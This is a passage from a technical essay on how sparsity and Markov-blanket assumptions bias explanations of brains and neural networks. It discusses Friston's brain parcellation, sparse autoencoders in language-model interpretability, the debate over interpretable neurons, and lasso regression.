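2. **Estimate the couplings.** They fitted a linear model in which the rate of change of each signal is a weighted sum of the signals plus noise. They ruled out couplings over more than 32 millimetres, but treated matching places in the two hemispheres as neighbours.
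3. **Remove weak couplings.** For each pair of signals, they compared the model with and without the couplings in both directions. If the odds favoured the simpler model by 20 to 1, they removed both, and otherwise they kept both. Nearly 60% of the couplings went.
4. **Choose a seed.** The signal most strongly coupled to the others became the internal state of the first particle.
5. **Draw its blanket.** This consists of the signals that influence the seed, those it influences, and the other influences on those.
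6. **Repeat with the remaining signals** until every signal belongs to a particle. The 1,024 signals formed 57 particles. The first had one internal, 29 active and 44 sensory states, and covered the primary visual cortex and nearby areas.
7. **Move to a larger scale.** They dropped the internal states, summarised each blanket by a few slowly changing patterns, and returned to step 4 with these patterns as the new signals. The 57 particles became five, each roughly the size of a lobe, and then one.

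Friston and colleagues found that activity became slower at each larger scale. At the largest scale, it resembled the very slow fluctuations seen in resting brains. They conclude that short-range coupling is enough to produce such patterns. This result is useful, but the slowing is partly built in because step 7 keeps only slow patterns.

### Why the procedure always returns boundaries

Steps 4 to 6 produce a partition from any set of couplings, because some signal always has the strongest coupling, or ties for it, and the process continues until no signals remain. Leftover signals that cannot serve as an inside become particles that consist only of a blanket. The procedure infers independence from missing couplings and does not test for it in the recordings.

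Suppose ten identical parts form a ring, and each is coupled in both directions to its two neighbours. No place in this ring is more of a boundary than any other. If part 1 is the seed, its blanket contains parts 2 and 10, which are coupled to it, and parts 3 and 9, which are coupled to those. The first particle is then parts 9, 10, 1, 2 and 3. If part 6 is the next seed, the second particle is parts 4 to 8. Starting from part 2 and then part 7 instead moves both boundaries along by one part.

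Friston and colleagues acknowledge that any coupled system has "a vast number" of such partitions, and they call their choice of seed "sensible but somewhat arbitrary". One remedy they suggest is to compare many partitions and look for features that all of them share. That would be a more severe test than using a single partition, because a feature found in one partition might be absent from another.

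The data affect the number and positions of the particles, and the rough match with known anatomy may be meaningful. But a limit of 32 millimetres favours compact parcels from the start. Running the same steps on scrambled signals would show how much of the match comes from the limit.

### Connections that the partition would hide

This analysis cannot show a direct connection between regions 100 millimetres apart, unless they lie near matching places in the two hemispheres. If one region does influence the other, the model can represent this only as a chain of at least four shorter links, through intermediate regions that may have no part in the real mechanism. Friston and colleagues defend this limit on distance with anatomical studies showing that the density of nerve fibres falls steeply as distance increases. They also compared several limits and found the most support for about 18 millimetres,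 but their starting model already excluded anything over 32 millimetres, so the comparison could not have favoured a longer limit.

Step 3 can misrepresent one-way connections because it keeps or removes the couplings in both directions together. Suppose that removing a real but weak coupling lowers the model's log evidence (the logarithm of how well it accounts for the data, allowing for complexity) by 1, while removing the non-existent coupling in the other direction raises it by 5. The net gain of 4 exceeds the threshold of 3, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1, so both are removed. If the real coupling is strong, both stay. Friston and colleagues chose this rule because connections between brain regions almost always run both ways.

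The rule also affects the labels "sensory" and "active", which are supposed to reflect the direction of influence. In the ring, every coupling runs both ways, so the labels depend only on distance from the seed. Parts 2 and 10 count as active because no external part influences them, and parts 3 and 9 count as sensory because the seed does not influence them directly.

Mechanisms that share a region would also be hard to detect, because each signal belongs to just one particle at a given scale, and so the shared region appears in only one parcel. Changes in coupling strength would be hard to detect too, because the model treats each strength as fixed. The experiment was designed to change some couplings by directing the person's attention, and Friston and colleagues note that capturing such changes would require a nonlinear model.

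Their study cannot show how many real connections the partition hides, because nobody knows the complete wiring of the person's brain. They present it as a proof of principle. A direct test would need simulated recordings from a network with known long-range and one-way connections.

### A boundary in the model or in the world

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that researchers have mistaken a property of models for a property of the world. They call the original concept a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced it, and the physical boundary a "Friston blanket". Their argument has four premises:

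1. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a probabilistic model and serves as a tool for inference.
2. Its location depends on the modeller's choices, such as which variables to include and how strong a coupling must be to count.
3. Much of the free energy literature treats the blanket as a physical boundary. In 2018, for example, Micah Allen and Friston wrote that a system must conserve "its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket" in order to exist.
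4. This step from model to world needs an independent reason to think that the model's structure matches the world's, and the mathematics does not supply one.

They conclude that any claim about real boundaries rests on further assumptions, which its defenders have to state and justify.

The knee-jerk reflex shows why a Markov blanket may extend outside the body. A neuron in the spine fires if a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon or if the patient's brain sends a command. Because both can cause the neuron to fire, the hammer is in the command's blanket. Anyone who equates blankets with bodily boundaries has to count the hammer as part of the patient's sensory surface.

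In a commentary on the article by Bruineberg and colleagues, Friston denies that there are two kinds of blanket. He regards the supposed second kind as the original concept applied to systems that change over time. He accepts that he uses it to model the actual boundaries of living things. He also accepts that no single blanket is privileged, but denies that this makes the choice of blanket arbitrary. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that his version adds substantial assumptions about how the parts of a system influence one another.

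Other commentators dispute the third premise. Julian Kiverstein and Michael Kirchhoff argue that a blanket can represent a real boundary without literally being one. Mel Andrews calls the blanket a modelling device that implies nothing about nature by itself. Kiefer and Hohwy defend a realist reading in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, propose a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real.

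Marco Facchin strengthens the objection by pointing out that a blanket is always the blanket of something, so an analyst has to decide what is inside before looking for the boundary. The choice of seed in the brain study is such a decision. Spector and Graham (2022) add that the free energy principle does not indicate which variables are needed to understand the brain.

The brain study shows how easily the readings get confused. Friston's commentary describes it as an instrumental use of blankets, meaning a convenient way to model the data, but *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* cites it as evidence that brain regions really form "Markovian 'parcels'". The study cannot support that claim, because the procedure would have returned parcels whatever the brain was like. The instrumental reading avoids this problem, but it requires the parcels to be useful,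 for example in predicting what happens when someone stimulates a region. Bruineberg and colleagues show that finding such boundaries in a model is not enough to establish that the brain has them, but they do not show that the brain lacks them.

### When a missing coupling implies independence

A more technical dispute is whether missing couplings imply independence. Suppose an external state changes so slowly that it is effectively constant from one day to the next. A sensory state registers it every day with a new random error, and an internal state copies the previous day's sensory reading. If the external state and the errors all have variance 1, the correlation between the internal and external states is 0.71. Controlling for today's sensory reading reduces it only to 0.58, because the internal state still carries information from yesterday's reading. The sensor's present state is therefore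 not a Markov blanket, even though the internal and external states are coupled only through the sensor.

Missing couplings do imply independence in one class of linear systems, where every influence is equally strong in both directions and the noise is the same everywhere. But Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry cannot be assumed in the brain.

Bruineberg and colleagues report that Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) showed, in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, that identifying Markov blankets from couplings is ambiguous and agrees with Pearl's definition only under extra conditions. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that the principle covers only blankets that arise from sparse coupling, and admitted that early versions had not made this explicit. Their reply excludes the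 counterexamples but leaves open whether a given brain has a blanket of this kind.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined how large that class is among linear systems. Part of a noisy system's motion pulls it towards its most probable states, and another part, called solenoidal flow, circulates around them. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) requires that solenoidal flow not couple internal and external states. Aguilera and colleagues found that systems without such coupling are rare.

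*Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies that the absence of solenoidal coupling was never a strict test of whether something counts as a system. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that the critique found an ambiguity in the equations but argue that the critique misinterprets free energy. Neither point justifies inferring independence in a particular brain without checking.

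Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, ran such a check on a simulated chemical reaction. The reaction forms spots that grow, divide, compete and die, which makes them look like good candidates for having blankets. Across 96,315 observations of spots, the concentration of one chemical inside a spot correlated at −0.24 with its concentration just outside. Pearson took the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge as the blanket. Controlling for this flow weakened the correlation only to −0.19, removing about 38% of the shared variation. A true blanket would remove nearly all of it.

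A measure that also detects curved relationships gave a worse result, a 73% rise in dependence. Pearson says this happened because the flow depends on the concentrations on both sides, which makes it a common effect, like the flooded road in the weather example. Controlling for the concentration at the edge lowered the dependence, but only by 19%.

A thicker boundary, a band of surrounding fluid about as wide as the spot's radius, did screen the inside from everything beyond it. The spot's visible edge and its statistical blanket are therefore in different places. Pearson notes that any system with short-range influences would behave this way, so the result is not evidence that the spots infer anything. These results come from one simulated system and from average concentrations, and Pearson acknowledges that some other division of the full system might screen better.

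A linear version of the same check may be possible for the brain parcels. The first particle has 73 blanket states, and 360 scans are probably enough to estimate roughly whether its internal state is still correlated with the rest of the brain once those 73 are known.

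## Sparsity priors on features

The brain parcels are groups of recorded signals, and the analysis takes those signals as given. Neural network researchers have often doubted that the units they can record are the right ones, because a single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many therefore search for new units, called features, and assume that only a few are active at any moment.

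### Sparse coding

The idea comes from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to know why many cells in the early visual cortex respond to small edges at particular angles. They searched for a set of patterns from which they could rebuild patches of natural photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch. They found small, slanted edges much like those the cells respond to, although the search used no information about the cells. Here, assuming sparsity helped to reveal a mechanism.

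Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write the objective of sparse coding as

minimise Σ ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ R(z), with every entry of z at least 0

where the sums run over all the inputs. Here x is one input, such as the pixel values of a patch. The columns of D are the patterns, and z, the code, lists how much of each pattern to use. The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) is the sparsity penalty, usually the sum of the amounts in z, and λ sets its weight. The patterns may have a length of at most 1, since otherwise the search could avoid the penalty by making the patterns longer and the amounts smaller.

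Suppose there is one pattern, λ is 1, and a patch contains 2 units of the pattern. The objective is (2 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 1.5. If the patch contains only 0.4 units, the best value of z is 0. The penalty therefore makes a strong feature look weaker than it is and removes a weak one.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) follows Olshausen and Field in treating the penalty as a prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the input is proportional to the probability of the input given the code times the prior probability of the code. If the reconstruction errors are normally distributed with variance 1/2, and the prior probability of a code is proportional to exp(−λR(z)), the most probable code minimises the objective above. With λ = 1, each extra unit of activity makes a code about 2.7 times less probable before the input is seen. No code has a probability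 of zero, but each input has its own code and its own penalty, so collecting more inputs does not weaken the prior's effect on any one code.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that calculates the code in a single step instead of searching for it:

z = g(Wᵀx + b), and the reconstruction is Dz

The input x is now a model's internal activity, such as the running total at one token (a word or part of a word). The SAE's encoder multiplies x by the weights W, adds a constant b and applies a function g that sets most entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds x from the remaining entries. Each entry of the encoder's output z is a latent, which researchers usually read as one concept. An SAE for a small language model may have 16,384 latents, with 40 active at each token.

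The case for using SAEs on language models depends on two ideas. The first is that a large collection of texts covers a huge number of concepts, but any one passage contains few of them. The second, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which rarely interfere because the concepts rarely occur together. If both are right, a sparsity prior matches how the network stores concepts and can recover them separately.

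### Seven weekdays on a circle

Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane. Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, so that each day is about 51° from the next. An SAE with one latent for each day can reconstruct every day perfectly with only that day's latent active.

These codes contain no information about the order of the days, because each day's code has its 1 in a different place and any two codes are the same distance apart, √2. In the two coordinates of the plane, distance reflects the order. Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday, 1.56 from Wednesday and 1.95 from Thursday, and the same pattern holds for every other day.

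The penalty favours seven latents, one for each day, over two coordinates. Each day has a penalty of 1 when its own latent is active, whereas the absolute values of the two coordinates add up to 1.27 on average. (An SAE would need four latents to represent the coordinates, because activations cannot be negative.) The penalty depends only on how active the latents are, so having more latents does not in itself increase it.

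This matters if the network uses the circle to calculate. It might work out "three days after Friday" by rotating Friday's position by three steps, or 154°. An analyst who looks only at the latents would see Friday's latent active at the start and Monday's at the end. Across all 49 possible questions, the calculation would look like a table of memorised answers. Every latent would have a clear meaning and the reconstruction error would be zero, so nothing would suggest that this account was wrong.

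The decoder's seven directions still lie on the circle, so an analyst who compared them with one another would find the order of the days. But researchers commonly interpret latents one at a time, by collecting the texts that activate each one most and asking a language model what they have in common, and this procedure would not reveal the circle.

### What different encoders can isolate

SAEs differ in what they miss. Hindupur and colleagues show that the choice of g adds structural assumptions to the sparsity prior. They describe g as a projection, which takes the list of numbers v = Wᵀx + b and returns the nearest list in an allowed set S. In the common ReLU design, S contains every list without negative entries, so the encoder turns v = (0.9, 0.4, −0.3) into (0.9, 0.4, 0). In the TopK design, S contains only lists with at most k entries above zero, so with k = 1 the encoder turns the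 same v into (0.9, 0, 0). JumpReLU, which combines two projections, sets every entry below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

The encoder determines each latent's receptive field, the set of inputs that activate it. For a latent to represent exactly one concept, its receptive field has to contain all the examples of that concept and nothing else. Each encoder design can therefore isolate only concepts with certain shapes.

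| Design | Receptive field of a latent | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | Everything on one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others |
| TopK | A group of cones that spread out from a centre | Concepts differ in direction, and all have the same number of dimensions |

A ReLU latent has a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate a concept that lies between two others on a line. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with weak examples near 1, moderate ones near 2 and strong ones near 3. A ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of some point on the line. It can isolate the weak examples or the strong ones, but any latent that is active at 2 is also active at 1 or at 3.

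TopK has trouble with concepts of different sizes. The encoder uses the same number of latents for every input, so a concept that varies in 30 independent ways gets no more latents than one that varies in six.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 if a latent is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. In a two-dimensional data set, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a concept that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that it could not. (A latent that responded to every example of its own concept and of two other, equally common concepts would score 0.5.) TopK did somewhat poorly on both concepts.

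In a second data set, five concepts occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 of 128 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80% of the variation in a concept only when k was larger than that concept's number of dimensions. A small k was therefore too low for the higher-dimensional concepts, while a large k gave the simplest concept far more latents than it needed. The ReLU and JumpReLU designs adjusted the number of active latents and explained 80% of the variation for nearly every concept. However, when they used many latents, some latents became active for several concepts at once.

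The team then designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both problems. Each latent has a prototype, a point in the space of inputs, and its activity depends on how close the input is to that point:

z = the nearest list to −λ × (squared distances to the prototypes) whose entries are at least 0 and add up to 1

Here λ controls how quickly activity falls with distance. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 on the line and λ = 1, an input at 2 gives the code (0, 1, 0), so the middle concept now has its own latent. An input at 2.2 gives (0, 0.8, 0.2), and the sum of the prototypes weighted by this code is again 2.2. The number of active latents can vary between inputs. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both concepts in the two-dimensional test. With one setting, the number of latents it used for each of the five concepts almost exactly matched that concept's number of dimensions.

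Tests on real networks gave similar but less clear results. Hindupur and colleagues trained a small transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar and treated parts of speech as the concepts to find. SpaDE again had latents with a perfect score, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and TopK needed a different k for each part of speech. They also trained SAEs with 200 latents on the activity of DINOv2, an image model, as it processed photographs of ten kinds of object. SpaDE had the most specific latents for every kind and perfect ones for a few, including French horns and petrol pumps. Other SpaDE latents responded to the background of a picture, the fins of a fish or the snout of a dog.

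The artificial tests are good evidence that the encoder's assumptions matter, since the failures matched the predictions. The image test is weaker evidence about mechanisms, because nobody knows whether DINOv2 itself uses the ten categories chosen for scoring. SpaDE also had an advantage because its designers built it for the two properties they tested. They acknowledge that it assumes concepts are separated from one another, and that it may split a concept into overly narrow pieces if the sparsity is too strong. All their tests used mutually exclusive concepts, but the ideas in a sentence seldom exclude one another.

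Whether SpaDE shows the order of the days of the week depends on λ. If each day has a prototype and λ is 1, Monday's code is 0.84 on Monday's latent and 0.08 each on Sunday's and Tuesday's, so the order is visible. If λ is 2, only Monday's latent is active and the order disappears again. A researcher who didn't already suspect that the days form a circle would have no particular reason to choose 1.

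### Concepts that last from word to word

The objective also contains an assumption about time. An SAE encodes each token separately, and the total penalty is the sum of the penalties at all the tokens. Lubana and colleagues point out that, because adding penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the prior for a whole text is

P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

which means that the code at one token is independent of the codes at all the others. Suppose a latent for Harry Potter is active at 1% of tokens overall. Under this prior, the chance that it is active at ten given tokens in a row is 1 in 10²⁰, but in a novel about him this might happen on every page. The prior also gives the number of active latents the same distribution at the beginning of a text as at the end.

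Neither assumption matches the language models that Lubana and colleagues examined. The number of dimensions needed to describe a model's activity rose steadily as the text went on. At a typical token, combining the activity at the previous 500 tokens could reproduce up to 80% of the variance in the activity. Some of this is expected by chance. In Gemma 2 2B, the model used for most of the later tests, the activity has 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would account for about 22% of a random vector. The rest still reflects a large dependence on context.

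SAEs may still retain the information despite this mismatch, because data can override a prior. To test this, Lubana and colleagues split the activity over time into a slow part and a fast part with equal energy, and measured how closely different codes resembled each part on a scale from 0 to 1. Three kinds of standard SAE scored between 0.35 and 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part. They therefore retained some of the slow information but gave more weight to recent changes.

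Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis. It works in three steps:

1. An attention layer compares the current activity with the activity at earlier tokens, and forms a weighted average of the earlier codes. This is the predictable part.
2. The method subtracts the predictable part from the current activity and passes the remainder to an ordinary SAE, which produces the novel part.
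3. Training adjusts both parts together to reduce the reconstruction error, but requires only the novel part to be sparse.

On web text, its reconstruction error was 0.139, the same as that of the best standard SAE, so the two methods can't be ranked by error. But they gave very different descriptions. In the sentence "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, although most readers first take it for a noun. Groupings based on the predictable part linked the words correctly, whereas those based on standard SAE codes matched the mistaken noun reading. In 50 short stories, the predictable part was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. In conversations, it separated the user's words from the assistant's.

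A weighted average of earlier codes will usually change slowly whatever the model is doing, so the smoothness of the predictable part is partly built into the method, as the slow patterns in the brain study were. That smoothness does not show that the model uses the predictable part as a unit.

An intervention tests this more directly. Lubana and colleagues gave the model a long list of words produced by a random walk on a small graph, where only neighbouring words could follow each other. The model learned which words were neighbours, and the predictable part reproduced the layout of the graph. The researchers then replaced the activity at the last token with the predictable part's representation of another word. The model's next prediction changed to fit that word's neighbours for only four of the nine words, but no other code they tried could do this.

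Temporal Feature Analysis itself assumes that the novel parts at different tokens are independent. Lubana and colleagues admit that this may be false. For instance, a surprising word often leads to others. They also found that in a layer about 81% of the way through a Llama model, the novel part eventually accounted for most of the reconstruction. They suggest that late layers may discard context not needed to predict the next word, in which case ordinary SAEs could be better suited to those layers than to earlier ones.

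### Splitting, absorption and interference

Researchers have reported three recurring problems with SAEs, and a sparsity prior could produce each of them even if the network's own representation were simple.

In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. The weekday circle shows how this could happen. Suppose the model also represents times between the days, so that late Monday evening lies halfway between Monday and Tuesday. With seven latents and one active at a time, the best reconstruction of that point misses 19% of its squared length. With 14 latents evenly spaced round the circle, the worst-case error is 5%, and with 28 it is about 1%. Each larger SAE gives a better reconstruction and a new set of narrower "concepts", even though the circle stays the same. Lubana and colleagues prove more generally that if an SAE has low error and may use no more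 latents than the number of dimensions in which the activity varies locally, then some neighbouring points must activate different sets of latents.

In absorption, a latent for a general concept fails to respond in some cases because a more specific latent responds instead. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular directions of length 1 and adds them whenever the text mentions a dog. An SAE with a separate latent for each would have a penalty of 2 for every dog, while a single latent pointing halfway between them would reconstruct the same activity with a penalty of 1.41. The SAE therefore tends to learn a "dog" latent that includes "animal", and an "animal" latent that responds to cats and horses but not to dogs. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the model does not treat dogs as animals.

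The third problem is instability, in which two training runs on the same data return different latents. If activity is spread evenly around the circle, seven latents can start at any point and give the same error, so different runs can return different sets. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that mismatched assumptions may explain reports of instability in real SAEs. If so, instability is a useful warning of a mismatch. Absorption may not produce this warning, because every run has the same reason to merge "animal" and "dog".

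Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, examine how an SAE's design affects the relationships among its latents. Researchers have usually measured interference between two latents by the overlap of their directions. Costa and Tolooshams argue that overlap matters only if both latents are active together. They define effective interference as

I = (overlap of the two directions) × (how often both are active) × (average product of their amounts when both are active)

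In the weekday example, the directions for Monday and Tuesday have an overlap of 0.62, but their latents are never active together, so their effective interference is zero.

Interference causes errors when an encoder reads amounts along the same directions the decoder uses to rebuild the activity. Suppose the activity contains 2 units of one concept and 1 unit of another, and their directions overlap by 0.5. The encoder then measures the first concept as 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, which is too high. Training can fix this by moving the directions apart until they are at right angles. But an encoder with a constant term can subtract the average excess instead. An encoder can also scale down its measurements or, if its directions can differ from the decoder's, read each concept along a direction at right angles to the other concept's.

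Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of SAE on a language model with 160 million parameters. When the encoder and decoder had to share directions and no other adjustment was available, latents that were often active together ended up with directions nearly at right angles. Many such pairs kept a positive overlap in SAEs whose encoder had its own directions, and interactions between latents accounted for about 40–50% of the reconstruction's energy in those SAEs, counting positive and negative interactions together.

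If a network stores two related concepts in overlapping directions, one SAE might show the overlap and another might remove it. A researcher who used the angle between latents to measure how the network relates the two concepts would get an answer that depended partly on the encoder. Costa and Tolooshams do not say which design is closest to the truth. Their measure describes an SAE's learned latents and cannot show whether those latents match the network's concepts.

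### A tool for discovering unknown concepts

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of this criticism. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, and that the main negative results come from a different kind of task. In one of the studies they discuss, researchers trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers based on SAE latents did no better than classifiers based directly on the model's activity. In another study, asking a language model to include a concept in its answer worked better than turning up the matching latent. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs a lower priority.

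In all these tasks, the researcher names the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues explain that this puts an SAE at a disadvantage, because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activity. An SAE is more useful when the question is open, such as which features of a news headline attract readers. One project trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This approach produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

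In one example, a language model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" by ending the second with "rabbit". Using a close relative of an SAE, researchers found that a unit for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. They confirmed by intervention that the model was planning the rhyme. Few people would have known to look for that concept at that point.

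Peng and colleagues also respond to the criticism that latents are unreliable. They argue that researchers can check a concept found with an SAE by other means, for example by labelling the headlines themselves and testing whether the concept predicts engagement. This works well against false or distorted latents. It also handles absorption, because a person labelling texts about animals will include those about dogs. But it does not help with concepts that the SAE does not reveal. If each weekday has its own latent, researchers can confirm all seven and still have no reason to test whether the days form a circle. The defence therefore supports using an SAE to list candidate concepts, but not treating that list as complete.

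### The return to single neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) questions whether new units are needed at all. It argues, as a working hypothesis, that the neurons of most networks are already understandable. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, counting positive and negative activity in the same neuron as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, by contrast, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

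Cammarata's explanation is that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. A neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars, which seemed to show that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Other neurons seem to start with one meaning and acquire related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

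Cammarata also retrained the image model with design improvements that are now standard. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. This counts against superposition in that model, because a shortage of neurons should have forced unrelated concepts to share them.

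*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, supports part of this view. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible, but its output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

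Not everyone accepts the broader claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Both objections could hold even if most neurons have one main job, because a description of every neuron would not explain how they work together. The 90% figure is also uncertain because, as Cammarata acknowledges, it depends on how weak an activation must be for the analyst to ignore it and on what counts as one job.

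*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, Goodfire, gives more precise measurements for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at every step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one kind of role or one that was far more important than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

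These measurements support a form of sparsity, but a small share of a large network can still be a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share was also higher than 7.8% when a block of neurons that processes every token was included: about 18% under their rule for choosing neurons, or 12% under a more efficient one. An explanation with hundreds of thousands of active parts per token is not sparse in the sense that first made SAEs attractive.

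How well the sparsity prior fits depends largely on where in the network researchers apply it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the running total that passes between layers, but not in the neurons. This is partly because the running total has a much greater need for compression, and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, a learned dictionary may still be appropriate for the running total, which many SAEs are trained on, but the network's own units would be a better starting point inside a block of neurons.

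Neurons also need no additional training and cannot be artefacts of an SAE's encoder. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents had a similar weakness compared with trained classifiers, so it may be common to methods that look for general-purpose concepts and then apply them to a specific task.

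Studying neurons one at a time also assumes that the meaningful unit is a single neuron. Suppose seven neurons each respond to a different day of the week. A test of individual neurons would class all seven as perfectly interpretable. Yet they could add seven evenly spaced points on a circle to the running total, and later layers could use that circle to count forward from Friday. To discover this, an analyst would have to compare the directions in which the seven neurons write, or move the activity one step round the circle and see whether the model's answer changes to the next day.

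## Sparsity priors on connections

A sparse autoencoder favours explanations in which few features are active at once. Many explanation methods also favour sparse connections, where each part of a system depends on only a few others. They do this because data are limited. A recording of 100 neurons has 9,900 possible one-way connections, and a short experiment cannot measure them all accurately. If the real mechanism consists of many weak connections, these methods may miss it.

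### A hundred weak inputs

The lasso is a standard method for finding a small set of influences. It predicts a quantity y as a weighted sum of inputs and chooses the weights that minimise

½ × (average squared error) + t × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

As in sparse coding, the penalty shrinks large weights and removes small ones. When the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and data is plentiful, it removes weights with magnitude below t and reduces the magnitude of the rest by t.

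Suppose y depends on one input with strength 0.5 and on 100 others with strength 0.05 each. An input contributes the square of its strength to the variance of y, so the strong input contributes 0.25 and the weak ones together contribute 100 × 0.0025, which is also 0.25. With t = 0.1, the lasso reduces the strong input's strength to 0.4 and sets the weak ones to zero. If the rest of y is noise with variance 0.5, the true weights account for 50% of the variation in y and the lasso's weights for 24%. An analyst would probably attribute the remaining 76% to noise, although about a third of it comes from the inputs.

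The inputs a sparsity prior removes can together matter more than the one it keeps. Raising the strong input by 1 raises y by 0.5, but raising each of the weak inputs by 1 raises y by 5 in total. A sparsity prior can therefore miss diffuse mechanisms, in which many weak causes add up; distributed mechanisms, in which many parts share a job; and modulatory mechanisms, in which a chemical signal slightly alters many cells.

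Collecting more data at the same t does not recover the weak inputs. Analysts usually choose t by checking predictions on new data, which favours a lower threshold as data accumulate, but detecting a correlation of 0.05 takes about 3,100 samples for an 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level, compared with about 30 for a correlation of 0.5. Testing the weak inputs as a group takes far fewer samples, because the sum of all hundred has a correlation of 0.5 with y, the same as the strong input. But the analyst must know which inputs to add up, and if half of them had a strength of −0.05, the sum would have no correlation with y.

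The example also depends on the weak inputs varying independently. If each pair had a correlation of 0.1, the lasso with the same threshold would keep all hundred, at a strength of about 0.04, because each input would also carry information about the others and so have a much stronger link with y.

### Signals outside the worm's wiring diagram

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the synapses between them. This wiring diagram, or connectome, is sparse, since chemical synapses join only about 2.5% of the possible pairs. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the connectome predicts the spread of signals. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded the responses of the others with a fluorescent indicator. They measured 23,433 pairs, or 66% of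 the possible pairs in the head.

A pair counted as functionally connected only if the second neuron responded reliably, and as non-connected only if it reliably failed to respond. The first group contains 1,310 pairs, or 6%. Many pairs met neither standard and remain undecided. The lasso has no undecided category because it gives every weak link a weight of zero.

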